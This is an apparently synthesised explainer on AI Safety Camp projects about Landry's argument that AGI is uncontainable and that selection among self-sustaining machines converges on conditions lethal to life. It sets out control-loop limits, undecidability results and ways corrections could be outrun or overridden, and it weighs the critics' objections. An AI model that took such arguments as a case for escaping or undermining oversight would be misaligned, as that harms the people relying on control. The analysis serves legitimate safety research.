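# AI Safety Camp projects on AGI uncontainability and substrate-needs convergence

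## What were the projects, who ran them, and what did they produce?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme in which teams spend some months on projects meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Linda Linsefors started the first camp, which brought 20 participants to Gran Canaria in April 2018. Since 2020 all but one edition have run online. AISC8 is the eighth edition. The tenth had 156 team members. Since 2023, each project has begun with a proposal from a research lead. The camp helps recruit a team, and the lead and team do the work together. Subjects range from the inner workings of language models to lobbying.

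From 2022 to 2025, a few of these projects dealt with the argument that no method can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long term. The argument comes from Forrest Landry, whom a commenter on the forum LessWrong calls "a systems theorist and philosopher of design". Landry publishes on his own website, in a note-taking format he devised, and also sets out his views in episode 181 of the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show* and the episodes that follow it. Remmelt Ellen, the camp's program coordinator, brought the argument to the camp and led most of the work on it.

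### What the projects mean by AGI, and the two claims about it

AGI usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the camp projects use the term differently. In *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (2023), Ellen, Linsefors and their fellow organiser Kristi Uustalu give Ellen's definition, "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning artificial parts that learn, operate, and maintain and reproduce themselves without humans. On this definition, a model that outdoes every living mathematician is not AGI if people still make its chips, run its power stations and replace its broken servers. The term covers all the machinery that keeps itself going, including factories, rather than one program with one goal. The definition matters because Landry's argument concerns parts that persist and multiply on their own, and has little direct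 bearing on AI that would stop working without human maintenance.

About machinery of this kind Landry makes two claims, and most of the disagreements in later sections concern one or the other.

Uncontainability is the claim that no method can guarantee that the risk of AGI killing all humans stays below a chosen limit over the long term. This does not mean that control would fail soon. But keeping the risk small in each period would not be enough, because the risk accumulates. If a safeguard held the risk of extinction to 1 per cent per century, independently each century, the chance that humans survived a hundred centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To keep the total risk below the limit, a safeguard has to make the risk per period shrink over time.

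Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that selection among AGI's components drives their effects toward creating the conditions those components need, and that these conditions are lethal to humans. A system's substrate is the physical material it is made of, such as silicon and metal for machines or carbon-based cells for organisms.

Ellen's November 2024 project proposal, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, uses two feedback loops to distinguish uncontainability from convergence. The first is a control loop inside the AGI, which senses what is happening, models and simulates what will happen next, compares that with what should happen, and makes corrections. Uncontainability is the claim that this loop covers too little to prevent an eventual outcome lethal to humans. The second loop runs through the outside world. Some code has physical effects that help maintain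 or multiply that same code, and such code makes up a growing share of the total. Convergence is the claim that this external loop covers enough to eventually reach lethal conditions.

Landry has to show both that there is a steady pressure in a lethal direction and that no correction is good enough to hold it off forever. Lack of control alone doesn't imply a drift toward harm. People cannot control the weather, yet it does not drift toward conditions that would wipe them out. A steady pressure toward a bad result, in turn, matters only where nobody can keep correcting it. Steel bridges rust steadily, but maintenance crews keep them standing for a century by repainting them.

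Ellen's wiki entry in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* gives the intended order of the claims. Researchers would first establish theoretical limits on controlling any AGI by any means. They would then describe a convergent dynamic, in which repeated interactions between AGI and its surroundings lead to unsafe conditions, and show that these interactions fall outside at least one of the limits. Finally, they would prove an impossibility theorem by assuming that AGI stays safe in the long term and deriving the convergence, which contradicts the assumption. The entry lays out a research programme, and a gap in the first step would leave the theorem unsupported.

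### How Ellen took up Landry's work

Ellen was doubtful at first, by his own account. He gave that account sixteen months after first reading a draft by Landry, shortly before a camp project on the argument was due to open, so he probably first read the draft in 2021. Few people in AI safety had heard of Landry. Ellen disliked the ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence that he had settled the matter. The draft also contained no call to action, and Ellen wondered what anyone could do if its conclusion were right. Still, some of its points stayed with him.

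Ellen was busy and let the matter drop more than once. A mutual contact, who had passed on the draft and had doubts of their own, then encouraged him to summarise the arguments for LessWrong. Ellen had just listed six "blindspots", aspects of the world that he thought the AI safety community tended to overlook. While drafting the summary, he came to think that Landry's arguments fell under all six. He may have been more receptive than other readers because he already believed that the community was missing things an outsider could point out.

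Landry sent written feedback, which raised new questions, and the two arranged a call. Landry suggested that probing the arguments would teach Ellen to handle common objections and so convince others. Ellen answered that his job was to find out whether the arguments made sense. The call lasted three hours. Ellen understood some of the answers, but others struck him as a "word salad" of terms that Landry seemed to define by one another, and Landry dismissed many of the follow-up questions as side issues. Ellen compared the experience to someone forcing him blindly down a narrow valley.

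After months of further probing and cross-checking, he changed his mind and concluded that Landry's way of defining concepts was sensible and had only felt strange because it was unfamiliar. By then he had tried to write seven summaries, and each had needed long one-to-one clarification before even a few patient readers could follow it. He later put the number at more than ten in his EA Forum profile, where he posts as Remmelt. He advised newcomers not to expect a short, precise and intuitive version, and to take months over the argument as he had.

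This history would make sense if the argument were sound but hard to explain, or if long exposure to one person's vocabulary had made it seem clearer than it is. The person who answered Ellen's doubts had also made the argument, so the obvious remedy was to have other people examine it independently. AI Safety Camp was a natural place to try this because it assembles teams of newcomers around a research question.

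### The camp editions

Landry himself took part in AISC7. Unlike the usual online camps, it was an invitation-only retreat, held near Prague from 9 to 18 October 2022, with eleven people present and one working remotely. The camp's list of outputs includes a team called "AGI Safety Impossibility Theorem", with Landry as its only participant.

The output was about a dozen texts on Landry's website. Some are narratives of how machines might displace living things. Others explain a single idea, such as the needs that follow from a substrate, or give an overview in the style of a stick-figure comic. Six reply to anonymised questions and objections on subjects including selection by stochastic gradient descent (the standard procedure for training neural networks), how an aligned system could drift out of alignment, and what sort of mathematics to expect. Not all of the texts were new. Landry wrote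 one the day after the camp, but made only minor edits to the comic and to a set of questions and answers on superintelligence. The work did not produce a theorem in the usual sense. In a proposal for AISC10 two years later, Ellen acknowledged that nobody had yet stated one in mathematical notation. Ellen explained that Landry had formalised his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and precise analytical language that other researchers could not easily check.

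The next edition, AISC8, opened the subject to applicants. It ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023 and asked team members for at least ten hours a week. Ellen led the project "Uncontrollable Dynamics of AGI", with Roman Yen and Shafira Noh as team members. They first set out to understand the argument, ask questions about it and find where it was ambiguous. They looked at the long-term convergence on extinction and the nearer path by which corporations automate more and more work in harmful ways. The three then pursued separate inquiries.

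Ellen's post *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* summarised for researchers why the problem of controlling AGI might have no solution. Ellen has used it more than any other statement of the case from the camp, and has continued to recommend it to people who propose to align superintelligence step by step. Yen studied the convergence thesis and the ways AI fails people in the short and long term, and wrote a post for readers outside AI safety, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Yen was also interested in collective governance, believing that safe development needs the participation of every community it affects.

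Noh's inquiry went furthest from Landry's own terms. Noh asked how the idea of an uncontrollable AGI might connect with the worldview of Islam, starting with how the Islamic tradition understands a machine as a being or a non-being. Noh later narrowed the inquiry to the Islamic gift economy, in which a product's goodness depends on the whole system that produces it, not on the end product alone. Ellen and colleagues list the posts by Ellen and Yen as the project's written outputs, alongside slides and a recording of the final presentation, but only summarize Noh's work.

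AISC8 produced explanations of the argument, which were useful because seven earlier summaries had failed to explain it. It did not produce the independent examination that was needed given Ellen's own history. The lead was already convinced, two of the three inquiries set out to restate the argument or find it a wider audience, and Noh's brought it into another tradition. Another AISC8 team, led by Karl von Wendt, also wrote about "uncontrollable AI", which could cause confusion. That team invented scenarios in which particular AI systems, such as a self-improving open-source agent, escape control. These scenarios do not rely on Landry's argument.

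Before AISC9, Linsefors tried to attract a more adversarial project on substrate-needs convergence. In September 2023 she included the topic in a list of projects she would like to see, at the camp or elsewhere. She thought the argument pointed at a real risk, but she did not know whether it proved that AGI cannot stay aligned or only identified one more difficulty to overcome. She also knew of no great write-up of the whole argument. She proposed, among other formats, an adversarial collaboration, in which people with strong opposing convictions work through a question together over months. For people who already doubted that alignment was possible, she suggested a project to work out which capabilities AI should never be allowed to reach. The camp's output list shows no AISC9 project on substrate-needs convergence.

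Ellen's conclusion that aligning AGI was impossible changed how the camp worked in AISC9, which ran from January to April 2024. According to *Funding Case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers opened applications for 29 projects, four of them in a special area for restricting corporate AI development. In a discussion of the camp's funding, Linsefors said the camp was split into two streams because she and Ellen held different beliefs about AI risk. Given his conclusion, Ellen wanted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible in principle but would need more time, so she welcomed efforts to slow AI down if their side effects were not too harmful. In her own stream, she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might help, and limited potential for harm. Each organiser could admit projects without the other's agreement,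 and most projects went into Linsefors's stream.

A project's presence in the camp means that one organiser accepted it, which matters when judging how much support the argument has. Linsefors was still trying to understand exactly why Ellen held his view, but she said this did not matter much for running the camp together.

Ellen returned to the argument itself in AISC10, from January to April 2025. The project, "Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability", aimed to express the first of Landry's two claims mathematically. "Hashiness" measures how thoroughly a function mixes the information it receives. Ellen was project lead, Landry was supervisor, and Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu were team members. The research lead was Anders Sandberg, a researcher and former co-author of Landry's. He was the first person other than Ellen or Landry to direct research on the argument at the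 camp. The organisers filed the project under the evaluation of AI risks, separately from the campaigning projects on their "Stop/Pause AI" list.

The camp kept its two streams after Linsefors stopped organising it. In *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 11*, the organisers assigned the Stop/Pause AI projects to Ellen and the conceptual and technical projects to Robert Kralisch, while Linsefors became an advisor. They planned the following edition for January to April 2026.

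Much of the writing on substrate-needs convergence was produced outside these projects. Ellen has published several series of posts on the EA Forum, including *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*. Will Petillo, who led an AISC10 project on a different subject (whether to think of language models as simulators, tools or agents), wrote a LessWrong sequence that explains the convergence argument step by step. His sequence sets out the reasoning more plainly than most of these projects' outputs, but the camp does not list it among them.

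## Why would machines' needs make Earth hostile to life?

Will Petillo condensed the convergence argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), the post that opens the LessWrong sequence. Ellen helped edit it to check that it matched the argument, at least to a first approximation. Petillo took no position on whether the argument is true and tried only to show that it is plausible. Showing that it is likely, let alone proving it, would take far more evidence and rigour, although some of the people working on it do claim a proof. Petillo writes of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI able to maintain itself and shape world events. The steps, in paraphrase, are these:

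1. Any system, however intelligent, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its surroundings only to a limited degree.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or replicates itself has effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some newly learned or assembled subsystems will eventually act in more growth-oriented ways than the ASI intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those subsystems over the ones that serve the ASI's original goals.
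5. Preserving the goal-serving subsystems against this pressure would take more control than any system can have.
6. Subsystems that meet their own needs with maximum efficiency therefore replace the others in growing proportion.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems have a competitive advantage over biological life.
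9. An ASI will therefore give way to the pressure to expand and, over the long term, destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its makers gave it.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 concern the limits of control. The others describe what selection would do if control fell short, and why life would not survive the result. Petillo treats the ASI as a population of components, with more fluid boundaries between them than between people. The argument applies whether one AI or many come to power, and however quickly this happens. It depends on the machinery being self-sufficient, a condition Petillo repeats in the introduction to the sequence, *Substrate Needs Convergence*.

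### What varies and what spreads

Petillo counts as variation the new code a system learns from its inputs, the changes in its hardware as machines assemble it, and the new connections between its existing components. Variation also includes cosmic rays flipping bits in memory, the nearest equivalent in a computer to the random DNA mutations people usually associate with evolution. Any of these changes can alter what a component does to its surroundings. If the altered effects help the component to last, grow or multiply, there will be more of it later.

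Suppose a network of automated factories learns its own maintenance schedules, and one version happens to order spare parts a little early. Factories running that version stop less often, so they build more equipment, which comes with the same schedule. The version spreads, along with side effects such as extra mining and waste, even though no component planned this or had growth as a goal.

When a commenter described the machines' physical needs as incentives, Ellen objected that needs do not give the machines a motive. Small dinosaurs had no motive to turn the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers, first for gliding and then for flight. The growths already existed, and selection adapted them to new uses. Ellen expects AGI to evolve in the same way, with existing code and hardware taking on new functions.

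In biology, small variants also sometimes defeat a much more capable host. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few resist and kill the body. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, infects a rat's brain and removes its fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. Petillo does not say whether an ASI would suppress rogue components better than a body suppresses cancer. Its intelligence would help, while its scale and complexity would make the task harder.

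Ellen points out a flaw in the parasite analogy that makes the argument stronger. A tumour harms the body that carries it, so evolution has favoured bodies that suppress tumours. But a variant that harms only humans could benefit the machinery around it. Selection would then work against the safeguard, which Ellen compares to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. The machinery might evolve excellent defences against its own breakdown but none that protect people.

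Selection favors a component wholly devoted to growth over one partly devoted to it, and favors either over one that does not pursue growth at all. Petillo expects new growth-oriented goals to be added to the old human-compatible ones at first, and to become more likely to displace them over time.

How far this goes depends on what opposes it, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a variant starts as one part in a million of a large population and multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than everything else, its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the variant to reach half the population, that ratio has to grow about a millionfold, which takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations.

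If a controller removes 2 per cent of the variant in each generation, the factor becomes 1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898. Since this is below 1, the variant shrinks, and after 1,390 generations it makes up less than one part in a trillion. The break-even removal rate is just under 1 per cent, so a controller that removed only half a per cent would merely delay the halfway point to about 2,800 generations. Growth-oriented variants can therefore die out even if selection favours growth (step 4). Ellen doubts that any controller could keep up, partly because removing the variants it can detect leaves more room for those it cannot.

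Ellen expects machines to reproduce their hardware in days to months. At one generation a month, 1,390 generations would take about 116 years, compared with almost 35,000 years at the human rate of roughly 25 years per generation. Landry estimates that selection among the components of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Carbon-based life took 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could start a mass extinction.

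Ellen gives three further reasons for the difference. Machines would begin with working functions that people had already built, and copying code moves very little matter. Earth is also further from the conditions that machines need than from those that living things need, so machines would change it more. The first two reasons suggest that machines would evolve faster than organisms. The third affects how much the planet would change, but has little effect on how soon. These reasons are not enough to derive a figure of 500 years, and Ellen has said that he cannot calculate the actual rate.

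### The contrast with instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a better-known argument in AI safety that agents with many different goals would plan to acquire resources, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. Ellen's example is an AGI that plans to make more computing hardware so that it can simulate the future more accurately. Substrate-needs convergence does not require a plan, because components whose effects sustain them become more common whatever the system is trying to do. Ellen expects both processes to operate in AGI.

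The difference affects which remedies could work. If the danger came only from planning, an AI whose goals truly matched human interests would be safe. Petillo lists four requirements in the standard account of alignment: developers can reliably instil goals, they have a way to select goals they would accept, they choose goals that suit humanity as a whole, and people use the safe systems instead of reckless ones. The convergence argument adds a fifth requirement, that systems which start out safe remain safe at scale and over the long term.

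Petillo assumed initial alignment because an unaligned ASI would probably kill everyone even without evolutionary pressure. Substrate-needs convergence therefore matters most in futures where alignment at first succeeds, and in those futures an AI would also be trying hardest to prevent that convergence.

### Why the needs would conflict

Petillo thought it uncontroversial that machines and living things have incompatible needs. Manufacturers make silicon wafers with heat and chemicals that would kill a person, and industrial growth has already damaged the natural environment. Merging humans with machines would only move the conflict inside each individual.

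Roman Yen gives a chemical explanation in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Carbon reactions generally take place between −100 and 500 °C, and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. Living things need oxygen and water, which make machines rust. Living things also recycle one another's atoms, but nothing alive can eat or decompose a machine, so matter that machines take up leaves the cycle. Ellen adds that hardware is useful because it is chemically inert at ordinary temperatures. Its parts keep their shape, so manufacturers can standardise them and run the same code on all of them, but reshaping the material takes extreme conditions.

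These facts show only that nobody could live inside a chip furnace. People already live on a planet with chip furnaces, because factories keep the heat and the chemicals indoors. Ellen grants that machines could control temperature and pressure locally, but argues that they would also need innumerable other conditions, which no built-in method could keep within bounds. The case for a planet-wide conflict of needs therefore depends on the claim that control falls short.

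One LessWrong commenter suggested that an ASI which foresaw the problem could change its substrate by moving to biological computers. Ellen replied that a system resembling living tissue all the way down to its proteins and cells would no longer be artificial, and would lack the general capacities the commenter had in mind. If it still used standardised parts, the argument would still apply. When Petillo asked about bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI, the answer was that substrate-needs convergence would apply only to a limited extent or not at all, unless the creatures uploaded their minds to machines. The theory therefore rules out only safe AGI made of standardised artificial parts, and leaves open whether other systems could do similar work safely.

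Yen considers the intermediate case of chips made from carbon nanotubes. They would be less toxic, but the machines might still reduce the supply of oxygen and water to protect their parts, and they would compete with people for matter. Yen notes that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources even though the two species are closely related. This suggests that competition is dangerous even between similar bodies, which makes the difference in substrate less important to the argument. Chimpanzees have also survived, though in reduced numbers, so the example is better evidence that machines would displace humans than that they would drive them extinct.

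The argument that machines have a competitive advantage over biological life rests on their speed and toughness. Hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a body does, and machines can copy code almost instantly, whereas people take decades to raise and teach a child. Ellen acknowledges that brains process information with much less energy than current chips, and that machine life needs a larger initial investment, which humans are now making. Once the mines, factories and power stations ran themselves, the need for that investment would no longer hold machines back.

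Petillo then argues that industrial expansion has not already destroyed the living world because people depend on that world. Societies have seen local collapses, and knowing that they could ruin themselves pushes them towards restraint. An AI on a different substrate would have no such built-in reason to stop. Petillo considers whether diminishing returns from consuming the last pockets of life would stop it anyway, but dismisses this as grasping at straws. Petillo says that because selection acts on every part of the ASI all the time, the sceptic has to explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits.

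That misplaces the burden of proof. Someone who claims that all biological life will disappear has to explain why nothing would interrupt the process, even for microbes deep in the crust. Human extinction alone would require much less, and Petillo's point about dependence is more persuasive for that narrower claim.

### No People as Pets

Even if the two ecosystems conflict, people could survive if something kept the ecosystems apart. In the dialogue *No People as Pets*, Landry argues that nothing would. According to Yen's summary, only the machines would have the materials and energy to build a strong enough barrier, and people could not stop them from breaking through it, so it would last only if the machines chose to maintain it.

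Yen reasons that they would do so only in return for something of value. In Yen's account, human economies rest on markets for physical labour, intelligence, and reproduction (by which Yen means sexuality), and every other trade combines these three. Machines would work more efficiently than people and in harsher conditions, and their intelligence would overtake human intelligence wherever energy was abundant. They would also reproduce in their own way, sharing no code with living things. People would therefore have nothing to sell, and the machines would have no reason to keep them, even as pets.

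The barrier would also have to stay perfect forever. A gap could let toxins in, or air and water out. Worse, a single self-replicating machine could slip through into an ecosystem where nothing competes with it or eats it, and multiply until it had consumed all carbon-based life. Yen argues that programming the AI to maintain the barrier would not help, because the AI continually rewrites its own code and could not foresee every action that might open a hole.

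Any fixed risk of a breach would add up over time, but a breach need not be permanent. Conservation teams have cleared invasive rats from entire islands, and a machine civilisation that cared about people could hunt down intruders too. The outcome would depend on whether it had enough control to remove them in time and whether its values led it to try. Linda Linsefors pressed the question of values in the comments.

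Linsefors saw a massive weakness in both the dialogue and Yen's summary. They show that humans would be of no use to the AI, but alignment researchers already assume this, which is why they want to build an AI that cares about people for their own sake. Linsefors added that hardly anyone expects an ecosystem of competing silicon life forms to be safe, so the interesting disagreement is about something else.

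Landry replied that alignment depends on metabolism. An agent needs energy to act, so it has to take energy from its environment and spend it in ways that support both itself and the people it serves. Landry's "general theory of alignment convergence" holds that two agents' alignment will converge over time to the degree that they share a metabolism and diverge to the degree that they do not.

The reply does not answer the objection. People share a metabolism and still go to war, and some spend money protecting species that will never repay it. Needing energy limits what an agent can do for others, but it does not determine what the agent values. Landry also said that no form of control could hold back the divergence. If true, that claim would answer Linsefors, but the argument about trade would then add little.

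### Could machines leave, cooperate or hold back?

A LessWrong commenter named Mitchell raised several more objections with Ellen, including that machines could use the rest of the solar system and so need not turn Earth into a foundry. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Populations don't make such decisions. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would avoid the effort of leaving and would have Earth's resources to multiply with. Ellen's reply is convincing for a population without central coordination, since species often colonise new places without abandoning the old ones. The availability of space would save humanity only if something forced the machines to leave Earth.

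Mitchell then asked why parents can toilet train an infant if nobody could convince a machine civilisation to stay off Earth. Ellen pointed out that infants depend on their parents, do only local damage when they disobey, and stop growing at adult size, and that evolution has shaped them to listen to adults. Mitchell accepted that evolution had not given AI these traits, but said that alignment research aims to design equivalents. Ellen agreed about the aim, and said the question was whether designers could build in constraints that would last once the machinery began to modify itself.

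Mitchell also observed that symbiosis has evolved before, so machines and living things might come to support each other. Ellen answered that past partnerships between organisms are a poor guide, because self-sufficient machinery would gain nothing from a partnership. Ellen's argument is more convincing, because symbiosis lasts when both partners benefit and Mitchell did not say what people would contribute. But machines that need nothing from humans might still benefit from living things, so Ellen's argument makes symbiosis look unlikely without ruling it out.

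Mitchell gave India's cows as an example of a more intelligent species collectively restraining itself, since the Hindu majority has never accepted using them for meat. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short for human evolution. Cows also need almost the same environment as people, give milk in return for being kept, and do go to slaughter or export in some parts of the country. Among machines, Ellen said, restraint would have to be nearly universal, because a small group that did not hold back could keep growing at humanity's expense. Another commenter suggested that the custom has an economic reason, since a family without enough land to graze a cow can still own one and let it wander onto other people's fields.

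The cows show that a culture can resist an obvious material advantage for a very long time, but they are weaker evidence that machines could do the same. Four thousand years is only about 160 human generations, and the restraint has had exceptions, which India's cattle can withstand. If Ellen is right that even a few exceptions among machines would be fatal, their restraint would have to be far more reliable. Mitchell thought a superintelligence might achieve this with many redundant safeguards, so that its restraint would fail only if all of them failed at once.

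Mitchell's broadest objection was to the claim that extinction is logically necessary. Mitchell accepted that pressure from substrate needs is real and wanted to see more ecological thinking about AI, but considered extinction only a plausible scenario and thought Ellen had weakened the case for it by calling it inevitable. It is easy to describe toy worlds in which an intelligent system keeps its own evolution in check, so whether one could do so in the real world depends on the facts. Mitchell said Ellen had, at best, an argument that the problem is unsolvable in practice.

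Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict corporate AI development. That may well be right as policy, but it does not support the stronger claim. Ellen also argued that a system, however intelligent, can control only a tiny portion of the effects on which selection acts. One reader of the exchange responded that this seemed more asserted than proven. Mitchell's toy worlds show that the conclusion needs a physical premise, namely that correction in the real world must eventually lose to selection. They do not refute Ellen, whose claim is about real physical systems.

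## Why could a superintelligence not correct the drift?

Substrate-needs convergence leads to extinction only if selection eventually overcomes correction. Ellen argues that this must happen in *The Control Problem*, the 2023 summary from AISC8. The summary leaves out the formal reasoning. It divides control into five steps and raises obstacles at each, mostly as questions for academics to answer.

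### The control loop and its limits

| Step | What the AGI has to do | Why it might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Measure conditions inside the machinery and in the outside world | Sensors miss some effects, and noise and compression lose part of what they pick up |
| Modelling | Build a picture of the world from those measurements | The world is more complex than any model of it, and the AGI will learn new code from inputs it has not yet received |
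| Simulating | Work out how effects will spread | Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to let them run |
| Comparing | Check the forecast against what humans need | The AGI has to weigh very different effects on one scale and rely on disputed values |
| Correcting | Act on the world to prevent the harm | Acting takes time, and local equipment may not reach effects that have already spread |

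Suppose a self-maintaining factory adopts a new coolant, and some of it leaks. To protect people, the AGI needs a sensor that detects the coolant, a model of where it goes, a forecast of what it does there, a standard for how much is too much, and a way to remove it. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry said that if any one of these steps failed, the whole effort would fail, and that every step faces insurmountable barriers, some from mathematics and others from physics, such as quantum uncertainty.

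These limits show that control is always incomplete, and Ellen accepts that this applies to every method of control. A thermostat measures only temperature and has no model of the weather, yet it keeps a house warm. As Ellen says, the important question is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Answering it would require estimates of both, and the summary gives neither.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

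Landry's best-known mathematical support is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some computable functions have a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property. So if safety is such a property, no algorithm can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe.

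*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains why no test can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. If such a test existed, it could be applied to a program that runs a harmless program and then does something unsafe. The combined program is unsafe only if the harmless one eventually stops. The test would therefore reveal whether any harmless program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

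The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. CSER notes that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Researchers have verified that an operating system works as specified. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts with proven properties. In one design, a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. This works for any model that always finishes its computation, although writing a judge that captures human values would be hard. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that the guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge assesses only one output at a time.

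In a LessWrong discussion, Landry argued that AGI counts as an arbitrary program because nobody can predict what it will learn. CSER had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system that keeps modifying itself can remain a program that someone can check.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. If the rule can make a safe program unsafe, under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update will change its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after the next update.

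That conclusion does not follow for every such rule. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update leaves it with an output for at most one input. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, and anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict this. The conclusion holds for some other rules, such as one that makes the next version's safety depend on whether an arbitrary program ever stops. No test can handle every form of self-modification, but a designer could choose a form that a test can handle.

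Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the problem, though the system would then be less able to improve itself. Pausing to check each new version would only prevent that version from acting before the check is finished. Gumbau Mezquita also says that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. An ASI could adopt only the updates it can prove safe, which would not require a general test but would mean rejecting some good updates.

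A proof about software would not fully answer Ellen, who is also concerned with the physical effects of hardware, since a factory can leak coolant even when its code is flawless.

### From unpredictable to uncorrectable

Most critics accept the first two steps of Petillo's chain, that control is limited and that some effects are unforeseeable. They mainly dispute step 5, that preserving the ASI's original goals would take more control than any system can have. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, readers called this the main crux, and Ellen agreed.

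Petillo illustrated step 5 with two physical systems but did not try to prove it. Molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially and eventually ruin any forecast. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, an ASI could not foresee the results of its actions.

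But a controller does not always need a long forecast. Suppose a harmful drift doubles every day. A small measurement error would grow about a billionfold in 30 days, so nobody could predict the drift a month ahead. A controller that measures the drift daily and removes three-quarters of it would still succeed, because the drift would halve each day (2 × 0.25 = 0.5). As with the growth-oriented variants, the controller succeeds only if it removes the drift faster than the drift grows.

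People have corrected harm that they did not foresee. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, without knowing that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer. Scientists recognised the danger in the 1970s, governments agreed in 1987 to limit production, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The correction worked because the damage was reversible and the people responsible needed the ozone layer too. Correction fails if the harm stays hidden until it is irreversible, or if the controller changes and no longer tries to prevent the harm.

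Petillo's follow-up post, *Lenses of Control*, takes up both possibilities. It distinguishes making a system do its job from managing the system's effects on the rest of the world. Aircraft engineers have mostly succeeded at preventing crashes, but have done much less to manage how jets affect society. Some of those effects, such as military demand, influence which jets engineers design next. Petillo thinks critics who cite reliable engineering are considering only the first task, while the convergence argument concerns the second. But the jet example is weak evidence that the second task is impossible, since Petillo says engineers have put comparatively little effort into it.

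Petillo also considers the objection that a well-meaning ASI would keep returning to good outcomes, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Petillo replies that evolution exerts a stronger pull because it acts on every part of the system all the time and exploits any flaw. The most dangerous variants would be ones that override the controller or change its aims. This is a good reason to worry about the controller, but a pressure that acts everywhere can still be weak enough to resist.

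In a later comment, Petillo expressed the dilemma as a formula, y = x^a − x^b, where y is the AI's effect on the world, x is its capability, a is how fast the power to control it grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. With a = 2 and b = 3, an AI of capability 0.5 has a slightly good effect (0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125), and one of capability 2 has a bad effect (4 − 8 = −4). Petillo worries that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop others from building dangerous ones.

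The formula assumes that b is larger than a, which is the point in dispute. Even if b is larger, the formula does not show when control would fail. If control started with a hundredfold advantage, so that y = 100x² − x³, the effect would stay good until capability reached 100. Petillo did not know how to prove that complexity outgrows control, and had found the existing writing on it too complex to follow.

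### How far the risk would have to fall

Because risk accumulates, even a small constant risk is eventually fatal. For example, a risk of 1 per cent a year leaves about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the chance is about 98 per cent, and it stays at about that level over any longer period. The dispute is therefore about whether the risk can keep falling.

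The annual risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year, one-half of 1 per cent in the second, one-third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so extinction is certain eventually. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is still about 93 per cent, and it does not drop to half for more than 10^29 years. A proof that safety must fail eventually could therefore be correct but have no practical importance. Ellen and Landry also need to show that safety would fail soon enough to matter.

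One commenter on Petillo's post saw no reason why small errors should build up to a disaster. The commenter argued that people run complicated systems with very few failures by keeping within safe limits and adding backups, and that an ASI should be better at this. Ellen agreed that engineers have this record but questioned whether it applied to machinery whose code and hardware keep changing.

Another reply cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. The company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and two earlier crashes had given them strong reason to be careful. In the reply's hypothetical account, one distracted worker forgot the bolts and another failed to inspect them. In ordinary engineering, people learn from such failures and the number of unknown factors falls. According to the reply, that number would never fall for an ASI, because the ASI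 keeps learning and changing.

The aircraft door failure shows that small mistakes can combine despite several layers of control, but not that they accumulate over time. Regulators grounded similar aircraft until they had been inspected, and flying has become far safer since the 1970s. The better argument is that humanity could not learn from its own extinction in this way. An ASI would have to learn from smaller failures, and nobody has shown that it would have nothing left to learn from them while new dangers remained.

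### Could error correction stop the variation?

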